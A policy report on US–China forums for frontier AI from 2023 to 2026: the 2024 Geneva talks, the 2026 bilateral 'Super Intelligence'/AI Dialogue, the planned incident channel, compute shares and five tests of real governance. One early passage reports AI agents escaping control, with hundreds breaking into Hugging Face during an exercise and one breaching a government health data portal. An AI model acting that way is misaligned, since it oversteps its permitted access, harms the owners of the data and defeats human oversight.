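# US–China forums for governing frontier AI: what exists and what has been tried

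## What a US–China forum on frontier AI would have to do

Most of the companies that build the world's most capable AI systems are in the United States and China, and since 2023 the two governments have tried in several settings to discuss the dangers of those systems. They held one round of dedicated talks, in Geneva in May 2024. For the next two years and four months, the subject came up only at larger gatherings or when their presidents met. In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up a bilateral dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. Whether such meetings amount to governance depends on what governance requires, so this section starts with definitions.

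### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and operating a web browser, unlike a program that only plays chess. Officials use the term similarly. The *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a state body that tests advanced models, applies it to "the most advanced AI systems".

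"Frontier" is a relative term, and the frontier moves quickly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, combines the results of many standard tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in March 2023, scores 125.8. GPT-4o mini, a cheap model OpenAI released in July 2024, scores about the same, at 127.0. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score, 166, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. An agreement that listed the frontier models of 2023 by name would now cover models that are no longer considered frontier.

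Governments worry that frontier AI models pose risks that cross borders. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* lists shared concerns that include attacks on infrastructure, help for people who want to build biological weapons, and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) that escape their makers' control. The last of these has already happened. In 2026, according to VOA, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal.

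### Why these two countries

The two countries' importance is clearest in their share of compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. According to the customs and production data behind Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. The training of leading models is even more concentrated. *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, by the commentator Dror Poleg, adds up the estimated training compute of the models in Epoch's database and finds that the two countries account for nearly all of it.

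The estimate that China has about a tenth of the world's compute is uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit) into China through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of the country's compute. Even the top of the range would leave China far behind, since Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) puts world capacity at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. A count by location also misses the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The US Commerce Department moved to restrict that practice on 16 November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

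The gap between the models is much narrower than the gap in chips. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models were an average of seven months behind through the end of 2025. The lag stayed between four and 14 months. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its model V3.2 on 1 December 2025, with a score of 144.6 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, so the lag was between seven and eight months.

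Tests from 2026 give similar or slightly shorter lags, though each measures something a little different. The British AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports tests of two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, on 70 hacking tasks with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best American models released four months before it. In a simulated break-in to a company network, which had 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as an American model almost seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025. However, it was comparing open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download and run) with closed ones, not China with America, and it tested only hacking.

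CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, evaluated GLM-5.2 more broadly and rated it level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind on hacking. China's best models probably trailed by about four to seven months during 2026.

Some measures show almost no gap. Stanford's AI Index for 2026, as summarized by Caixin Global (2026), counts 50 leading American models against 30 Chinese ones and reports that the difference in performance has largely closed. That was in April 2026, the same month AISI saw two closed American models make some of the largest jumps in hacking skill since its testing began. Since then, the gap on hard tasks has been clear. When AISI and CAISI asked models for full exploits, which let an attacker run any code on the target machine, the leading American models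 succeeded in 20 of 41 tasks and the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 in none, The Decoder reports. The size of the gap seems to depend on the test as much as on the models, with near parity on easier tasks and a lag of months on difficult ones.

A lead of a few months is too short for the United States to govern frontier AI alone. A capability that American companies hold back may well appear in a Chinese model within the year, and if that model is open-weight, nobody can recall it. But the lead is also long enough to be worth protecting, which makes joint rules harder to agree on. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official cited by VOA, points out that China remains close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any talk of cooperation. The two governments may also have different goals. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research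 institute, told a congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI to spread through factories, hospitals and schools as a general-purpose technology, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work).

### Kinds of talk, and what talk can produce

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Official talks, or track 1, take place between people who speak for their governments. Unofficial talks, or track 2, bring together scholars, company staff or former officials, who speak only for themselves. When serving officials join them in a private capacity, the talks are usually called track 1.5. Participants in unofficial talks cannot commit their governments to anything, but the talks can start earlier and go further because nobody has to defend a national position. American and Soviet scientists discussed nuclear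 weapons at the Pugwash conferences from 1957, years before their governments signed any treaty on them.

Official talks also differ in purpose. Two governments may only exchange views, or they may agree on rules, or on consequences for breaking them. The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 carried messages and limited no weapons. Their interim agreement of 1972 set a rule by freezing the number of missile launchers on both sides. Enforcement was always the weak part, because no court could compel either superpower. When the United States concluded that Russia had broken the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, its remedy was to leave the treaty in 2019. Any agreement on AI between Washington and Beijing would face the same limit. In practice, each side would have to enforce it by detecting breaches and penalizing the other, for instance by withdrawing from the deal.

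### Five tests

The five tests below are this report's own criteria for a genuine forum. No treaty or government uses them as a set. A reader who thinks them too strict can drop one and see whether the conclusions change.

First, the people who attend must be able to commit their governments. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a head of state, head of government or foreign minister can bind their country without written authorization, which most other delegates have to produce.

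The forum would also need continuity through a mandate and a schedule, so that the next meeting does not depend on the current state of relations. Trade offers a recent example. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a Board of Trade, it began work in late September, and its working group on agriculture held its first meeting in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, according to Anews' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026).

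To pass the test of subject, a forum must have the risks of frontier models on its agenda. "AI" covers so much that two delegations could spend a day on farm robots and language teaching without discussing those risks. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, avoids this problem by listing the chemicals it covers.

Creating obligations is harder, because a commitment counts only if it is specific enough that one side could be caught breaking it. The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, so deploying even one more would have been a violation. A promise to take safety seriously is too vague for either side to show that the other has broken it.

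Finally, each side needs some way to tell whether the other is keeping its commitments. The Chemical Weapons Convention sends inspectors into chemical plants. The Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme for years after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors.

A forum could have authority, continuity and the right subject, but it would govern nothing unless it created obligations. Even without obligations or checking, a forum such as a hotline can be useful. McGuire thinks that dialogue can build confidence and help each government understand the risks, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told VOA that a conversation about risk is the "low-hanging fruit" in the short term. Few specialists expect more soon. Chan, in The Straits Times, calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable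 future". Obligation and checking are therefore the tests that any current forum is most likely to fail.

### Where things stand, and how they got there

The September 2026 arrangement is the only dedicated one the two governments now have. Both governments' announcements, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side, commit them to the modest goal of working to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Washington calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using the Trump administration's preferred term for all AI, while Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at the time that neither government had made clear which incidents would call for a warning over the new channel.

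A few days before that announcement, the two sides had discussed AI in their regular trade consultations. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first dialogue on AI under that mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The presidents returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), which also gives the American account of what they agreed. The table lists these meetings alongside the main earlier attempts, including those at the United Nations and international summits.

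| Date | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | International Dialogues on AI Safety, England (unofficial) | Chinese and Western scientists hold the first meeting of the series |
| November 2023 | AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, England | The United States and China both sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| November 2023 | Biden–Xi summit, Woodside, California | The presidents agree to hold government talks on AI |
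| March 2024 | UN General Assembly | Members adopt an American resolution on safe AI, with China as a co-sponsor |
| May 2024 | Government talks, Geneva | American and Chinese officials hold their only round of dedicated talks before 2026 |
| July 2024 | UN General Assembly | Members adopt a Chinese resolution on AI capacity-building, with the United States as a co-sponsor |
| November 2024 | Biden–Xi meeting, Lima | The presidents affirm that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons |
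| February 2025 | AI Action Summit, Paris | China signs the closing declaration and the United States declines |
| July 2025 | World AI Conference, Shanghai | China proposes a world AI cooperation organisation |
| August 2025 | UN General Assembly | Members create a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trade consultations, United States | The two governments discuss AI under their trade mechanism for the first time |
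| September 2026 | Trump–Xi summit, Washington | The presidents set up the bilateral dialogue and agree to create an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | The presidents agree, by the American account, that humans must take part in military decisions that use AI |

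## The first government talks, 2023 to 2025

The first official US–China channel on AI began with a summit between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping on 15 November 2023 in Woodside, south of San Francisco. Each government published its own summary of the meeting. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders affirmed "the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve ..." through talks between the governments.

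Six months before the delegations met, Beijing presented the agreed talks to the Chinese public as cooperation, while the American public had heard that they would be about dangerous systems. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists government talks on AI, without mentioning risks or safety, among the kinds of dialogue and cooperation that the presidents agreed to strengthen. Xi grouped AI with climate change as a newer area in which the two countries had common interests. He also complained that American export controls, investment screening and sanctions were hurting China's "legitimate interests".

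The presidents settled little else about AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington research institute, called the AI result "modest" and noted that nobody had made clear what form the discussions would take or what they would cover. By contrast, the presidents agreed at Woodside to set up a counternarcotics working group and to resume military talks that already had names and procedures. The American readout ends with a list of subjects for regular working-level consultations, which runs from export control enforcement to agriculture and disability but does not include AI.

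Privately, the Chinese leaders may have wanted more than this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, appeared serious at Woodside about an emergency line for AI, though neither readout mentions one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper he believed they had "a conviction" about the need for cooperation. He also thought they felt much less urgency than the Americans did and expected a long process.

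### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The AI agreement was the slowest of the summit's three main ones to start. By the time the AI delegations met, the two countries' top generals had spoken by phone, defence officials had met in person and talks on fentanyl were under way, according to Radio Free Asia's *US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks* (2024).

Both governments announced an agenda the day before. A senior American official told reporters that the talks would cover risk and safety, "with an emphasis on advanced systems", and that their results would shape later rounds. He expected no agreements, and he declined to say whether the two sides might pledge to keep AI out of decisions on nuclear weapons. Han (2024), in *Beijing, Washington to hold first high-level talks on 'risks'*, reported that the delegations would also compare how they defined "risk" and "safety", and that the Americans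 expected no joint statement. None appeared, but because the Americans had expected this, the lack of a statement is only weak evidence that the talks went badly.

The Chinese announcement was broader. Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) says both sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern". The last item could cover almost anything, including chips. But the American official had used similarly open wording, calling the meeting a chance to communicate "respective areas of concern". He also said his delegation would bring up the Chinese military's use of AI.

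Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Chhabra was the council's senior director for technology and national security, and Center was the department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. They brought officials from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to the White House (2024), it included officials from the ministries of science and of industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The Japan Times (2024) counted roughly nine officials on each side.

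The governments published separate readouts a day later. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the Chinese readout in full, and CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) is Beijing's shorter English version. The table compares both with the American readout.

| | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | "Candid and constructive" | In-depth, professional and constructive |
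| What the sides explained | Their approaches to AI safety and risk management | Their views of the risks, their governance measures and their efforts to use AI for economic and social development |
| International rules | Global consensus on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | A global framework and standards, with the United Nations in the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
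| What comes next | The United States sees a need to keep lines of communication open | Both sides will carry out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

The two readouts have little in common. The only substantive point that the Chinese readout attributes to both sides is the uncontroversial one that AI brings opportunities as well as risks. Neither text gives a date for another meeting. Each side's complaint is one sentence long, and the American one is so short that it does not identify the misuse, as Keaten and Chan (2024) pointed out in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*. They also noted that a leading role for the United Nations could sideline the United States, so the two governments disagreed about where to make rules as well as what the rules should cover.

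Four people who were in the room later gave the Los Angeles Times a blunter account, saying that the Chinese officials treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. Center told NPR much the same in September 2026. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he calls his counterparts "professional and courteous" but says that they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan, who had overseen the policy but did not lead the delegation, is kinder about the result. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he concedes that the session produced nothing significant but says that the two sides identified critical areas of risk that needed more work. He does not list those areas, and neither do the two readouts.

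### Why the talks stalled

A common explanation is that the wrong people met. Singer (2026) writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls.

The list of delegates supports only part of this. A diplomat did lead the Chinese side, but four of the six Chinese bodies on the White House's list deal with science, industry, economic planning or the internet. Neither government published a full list of names, so those four bodies may have sent staff from their international offices who knew little about the technology. A foreign ministry chair is also normal for Beijing. When China held a similar dialogue with Britain in May 2025, another foreign ministry director-general co-chaired it and the same four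 technical bodies attended, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). However, the Chinese co-chair of the British talks came from the arms control department, whereas Yang managed relations with a region that includes the United States. That choice suggests, but does not prove, that Beijing treated Geneva as a meeting about the United States more than a meeting about AI.

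The evidence for a clash of agendas is much stronger. It appears in documents from before the talks (the Woodside readouts and the announcements of 13 May) and in the summaries both governments published afterwards. The participants' accounts match the documents, but every participant who speaks in them by name is American, and it suits the Americans to say that Chinese officials changed the subject. Beijing had said publicly the day before the talks that it would raise its own concerns. Chinese state media blamed Washington instead. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI*, unnamed observers say that an American "obsession" with competition over AI was hindering cooperation.

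The Chinese officials' reasons for preferring to talk about chips are harder to establish. Center thinks it was a tactic. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that Beijing tends to see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said Chinese officials found talk of AI escaping human control "a bit abstract" because it had little to do with how China was using the technology. This is consistent with Chan's testimony to Congress that Chinese policymakers care most about spreading AI through the economy. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the talks, doubts that the Chinese are as uninterested in the most advanced systems as they claim. He thinks they are behind because they lack compute, not by choice. These explanations are compatible, since an official who finds rogue AI far-fetched and suspects the motives of those warning him about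 it has good reason to discuss export controls instead.

Ryan Hass, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution who once worked on Xi's visits for the US government, blames poor preparation. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he calls the Biden administration's one attempt "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived expecting different agendas and results. Their mismatched announcements support his point about expectations. However, better preparation might only have exposed the disagreement sooner, because Beijing wanted Washington to loosen its chip controls, and Singer notes that in 2024 the United States refused to exchange chips for safety commitments.

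The change of administration only partly explains why there was no second round of talks, since Biden stayed in office for eight months after Geneva. American and Chinese officials could also still agree on a narrow point about AI while the dedicated talks were idle. At their last meeting, in Lima in November 2024, the presidents reviewed their governments' work on AI risks, according to the White House, and made the statement on nuclear weapons, which had taken more than a year to negotiate. Trump's return to office in January 2025 better explains what happened next.

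### The gap in 2025

A week after Geneva, RSIS (2024), a Singaporean school of international studies, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sullivan says that during the transition he urged Trump's team to continue the dialogue, and that they "didn't seem particularly interested". This is one outgoing official's account, but the new administration acted consistently with it. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled "Winning the Race", called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and did not propose bilateral talks on safety. As late as May 2026, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington institute, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave "almost no support" to formal discussions with China on AI governance, because they saw AI as a race that only one country could win.

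Beijing was still discussing AI with Western governments, and held a dialogue with Britain that May. In July, it proposed its own world AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. The British dialogue suggests that a general Chinese refusal to discuss AI probably does not explain the gap in talks with the United States, though China may not have accepted another round on American terms.

Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, after months of conflict over tariffs and a Chinese move to restrict exports of rare earths, which chipmakers need. AI came up only in passing. According to the Chinese account, Xi named it as one of several areas with good prospects for cooperation, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases. The White House fact sheet, published two days later, covers rare earths, fentanyl, soybeans and tariffs but does not mention AI. Trump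 told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips, though not Nvidia's most advanced line. The leaders did not revive the Geneva talks or set up anything to replace them.

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, later called it "remarkable" that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official conversation on the subject. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (2026), first published in English in Foreign Policy, she argues that the main obstacles were political, since experts from both countries were already discussing many of the technical questions in unofficial meetings. The events that ended the gap support her argument. The Los Angeles Times traces the change to alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking ability, released in spring 2026. That May, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to hold a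 government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

### Geneva and the five tests

The Geneva talks were official, but the people who led them had little authority to commit their governments. Chhabra, Center and Yang all ranked below minister and would have needed their superiors' approval for any promise. The Americans had come only to exchange views.

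Beijing called the Geneva session the "first meeting" of a dialogue, and American officials spoke of future rounds, so both sides seem to have expected more talks. But the presidents had not set a schedule, and no one was responsible for calling the next meeting.

The talks partly meet the subject criterion. The risks of advanced AI were on the agenda for the first time in talks between the two governments, and both readouts confirm that the delegations discussed AI's risks. It is unclear how much of the day they spent on frontier models, but participants' accounts suggest that it was less than the Americans wanted.

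The talks created no obligations, so neither side had anything to check. The closest thing to an obligation is the line in the Chinese readout about carrying out the San Francisco consensus. On AI, that consensus was an agreement to hold talks, which the two governments had just done.

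## The bilateral dialogue set up in 2026

At first, only China publicly mentioned a successor to the Geneva talks. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the American fact sheet on Trump's visit to Beijing that May, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and North Korea. It also announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment and states the purpose of each, but does not mention AI. On 19 May, in answer to a reporter's question, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries had agreed to hold government talks on AI. He added that they needed to promote the development of AI as well as improve its governance, Xinhua reported.

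The Beijing summit produced much less on AI than on trade. The boards had names and charters, while the AI talks had no name, date or leader. Stanford's DigiChina project, which follows Chinese technology policy, collected specialists' reactions in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Its editors summed up the new channels for dialogue as an "uncertain promise".

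In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to talk about AI before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), which drew on that report, said these would be the first such talks under Trump and would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions from competition over them. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda too.

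According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington wanted the talks because it feared China was pulling ahead, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. They also predicted that the Americans would tighten their technology controls anyway, which happened in November. On 7 September, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the two sides were in touch about AI, according to China.com.cn's *中美将举行人工智能对话？* (2026).

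### The September talks

The two governments finally discussed AI on 19 and 20 September, during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of trade with the United States, lead these consultations, which deal mainly with tariffs and export restrictions. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid, in-depth and constructive, almost the same words Beijing had used to describe the Geneva talks.

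When China's commerce ministry called the session the "first dialogue on AI", it meant the first under the trade mechanism and was not denying the earlier talks in Geneva. According to Global Times, the ministry's spokesman used the phrase at a briefing where he went through tariff cuts, the two boards and an extension of the trade truce, and then gave AI a single sentence.

The most detailed account of the session comes from the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News, which does not name its sources. According to its article *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), He and Bessent chaired the session themselves, and the teams discussed the potential risks of AI and the public interest in it and agreed to create an incident channel and meet again in the fourth quarter. Berkowitz also reported that Bessent had concentrated on the channel that weekend, which supports part of the newspaper's account.

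### One agreement in two texts

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. Late on the evening of the 25th, the White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government released a list of eight points of consensus on 26 September, published in full in China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026). The two governments issued no joint statement, so these two documents are the founding texts of the dialogue.

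| | American fact sheet, 25 September | Chinese list, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agree to establish it |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | An "exchange" by November 2026 | A dialogue in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, with no details | Agreed, with no details |
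| Position in the text | Under the heading of making the world safer for Americans, after arms control | Seventh point, between drug enforcement and pandas |

Apart from the name, the AI passages could almost be translations of each other. The Geneva readouts had almost nothing in common, and the change suggests that officials negotiated the wording beforehand. The remaining differences are small. The American text refers to the dialogue as if it already existed. Its deadline is looser, since "by November" would allow October, and its "exchange" could be almost any conversation. Xinhua's English-language *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) refers to the "next round", which sounds more like a formal meeting of delegations.

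Neither government named a chair, listed the ministries that would take part or gave a date for any meeting after November. The words "frontier", "safety" and "testing" do not appear in either AI passage. Neither government formally made the dialogue part of the trade talks. The Chinese list covers the trade consultations in its fifth point and AI in its seventh, and the Americans also put the two under different headings. In practice the dialogue is connected to trade, because Bessent and He ran the September session and United Daily News reports that preparations for the next one were going through the same mechanism.

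### The dispute over "super intelligence"

The two governments gave the dialogue different names because Trump dislikes the word "artificial". He told reporters on 26 September that it makes the technology sound fake, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. His administration has decided to use "super intelligence" in all US documents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The US claimed in its fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to use the new term.

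Beijing has not confirmed this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes Trump's online post that Xi "seemed to like" the name, along with the foreign ministry's reply that China "respects the US side's wording". The reply politely avoids contradicting Trump without adopting his term. HK01's *美國使用｢超級智能｣代替｢人工智能｣* (2026) notes that the Chinese list still uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence throughout.

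The dispute does not affect what the dialogue may discuss, because both terms cover all AI. But it could cause confusion later, and an agreement that used "superintelligence" would have to define it. Researchers have long used the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general when he calls it "almost completely good", while Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, uses the researchers' meaning when she calls for a ban on "artificial superintelligence".

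The White House announced an agreement between the US and Chinese presidents, but the Chinese government declined to say whether its president had agreed. This is also a small reason to be cautious about relying on one government's account.

### Brakes

Trump and Xi described the purpose of the dialogue differently in September. At the White House welcome ceremony, Xi said that both countries had the ability and the responsibility to develop AI well and keep it under human control. In his talks with Trump, he proposed that they continue the dialogue and work together to prevent misuse, and argued that the two countries should play to their strengths instead of guarding against each other. *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓* (Li 2026) reports these remarks and also quotes foreign minister Wang Yi's view that a driver should fit the brakes before setting off. Li heads the technology and cybersecurity institute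 at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state research body in Beijing.

Trump used the same image the day after the summit, telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out close technical cooperation: "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot." CBS News reported that he put the lead at a year or more, longer than the four to seven months that most tests in 2026 suggest.

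The contrast between Trump and Xi is partly one of tone, and neither leader's public remarks are a very good guide to what his negotiators want. Xi did not offer to slow Chinese development, and his call for the two sides to stop guarding against each other was also a call for Washington to relax its chip controls. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* noted that Trump had often dismissed fears about AI while Xi was more measured, but Trump's government had pushed for the incident channel.

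Trump sounded more open to rules in November, but not consistently. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen on the 19th, he said they had discussed AI and both wanted regulations, according to a Fox News report cited in Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. VOA, reporting on the same trip, quotes him opposing "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen, he also said that "we have to watch it".

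These statements can be reconciled. A president can accept some national rules and talk to a rival about risks while refusing any international body that would tell American companies what to do. A dialogue limited to exchanging views fits that position.

On 28 September, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry whether the new dialogue would be enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. Guo replied that the United Nations should remain the main channel, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The United States rejects global rules and China wants the UN to write them, so at present neither government sees the dialogue as a place for making rules that other countries would follow.

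### What Bessent promised

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue would guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange good practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and for keeping human judgment in command. He also mentioned the channel for warnings about serious incidents. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports the speech, including his caution that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences.

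The line about testing is the most important thing either government has said about the dialogue. Developers and state institutes test models before release to find out whether they can break into networks or help someone build a weapon. If officials compared methods, each government would better understand the other's test results. They could do this without handing over a model, so Bessent's plan does not directly conflict with Trump's refusal to "open it up". But good tests can reveal a lot about what a country's best systems can do, and intelligence agencies on both sides may object to sharing them.

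It is also only an American expectation. The Chinese list does not mention testing, and Beijing has not publicly accepted it as a topic. Two commentators in Chinese media have suggested related topics. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) proposes that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Sun Bingyan, of the University of International Relations in Beijing, says in Phoenix's *围绕AI议题，中美后续沟通重点是什么？* (2026) that they first need a framework that separates safety risks from questions of how each country regulates research, and that identifies the incidents they should report. Agreeing on those categories would be slow, but without them an exchange on testing could easily turn into an argument about regulation.

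### The November round

The presidents' meeting in Shenzhen produced one new point on AI, an oral understanding that humans should take part in major military decisions. In its summary, the Chinese foreign ministry said more generally that the two countries should prevent AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The meeting does not seem to have produced a new schedule for the dialogue.

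It is unclear whether the promised round took place. United Daily News gave the date as 27 November and reported that the two teams were meeting, sometimes online, to settle the agenda and the list of participants. No other outlet appears to have published that date, and no report or official announcement of a session had surfaced by early December.

This silence stands out because other groups' meetings that month are on the public record. Military officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The trade board's farm group met in Beijing a few days later.

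The round may have been delayed. If United Daily News is right that the September negotiators promised only a meeting in the fourth quarter, a December session would still keep that promise. Washington may also count the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the next "exchange". The Korea Times suggested in September that the American text referred to that meeting, and Bessent said beforehand that Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. But the Taiwanese report put the round eight days after Shenzhen, which suggests that the officials preparing it considered it a separate event. The two sides may also have met on 27 November without announcing it.

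As of 3 December, the next obvious occasion for news was the G20 summit in Miami, where Trump and Xi planned to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 within days.

### Why the Treasury

Finance ministries do not usually lead talks on technology safety. Bessent leads these because he is, according to Mint, the main American official for relations with China, and because regular trade consultations were already under way. In his November speech, he presented the AI dialogue and the trade and investment boards as part of one effort to "de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026).

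The arrangement gives the AI talks much closer access to senior leaders than they had in Geneva. A cabinet secretary and a vice premier discussed the incident channel on a weekend, and their presidents approved it by the following Friday. Bessent, who was with Trump on the trip to Shenzhen, says the dialogue began on Trump's instructions, according to *美国和中国启动新一轮人工智能对话* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik.

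It also means that the same officials deal with both chips and safety. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the November rule on remote access to chips, Mint reports. If Chinese officials raise export controls again, as they did in Geneva, they will be speaking to Bessent, whose department helps write them. That could make it possible to trade looser controls for safety commitments, but Bessent has shown no sign of wanting such a deal. After Shenzhen, he said he expected no change in policy on Nvidia's chip exports, and he told CNBC that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times.

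A trade dispute could also stop the AI talks. Global Times reported that He Lifeng complained to Bessent about new American trade curbs in a July video call. At the September summit, the two sides extended the trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November, so it will expire in January 2027 unless they renew it. If tariffs return, the officials responsible for AI will also be arguing over soybeans and rare earths, and either government could cancel a round of AI talks in protest.

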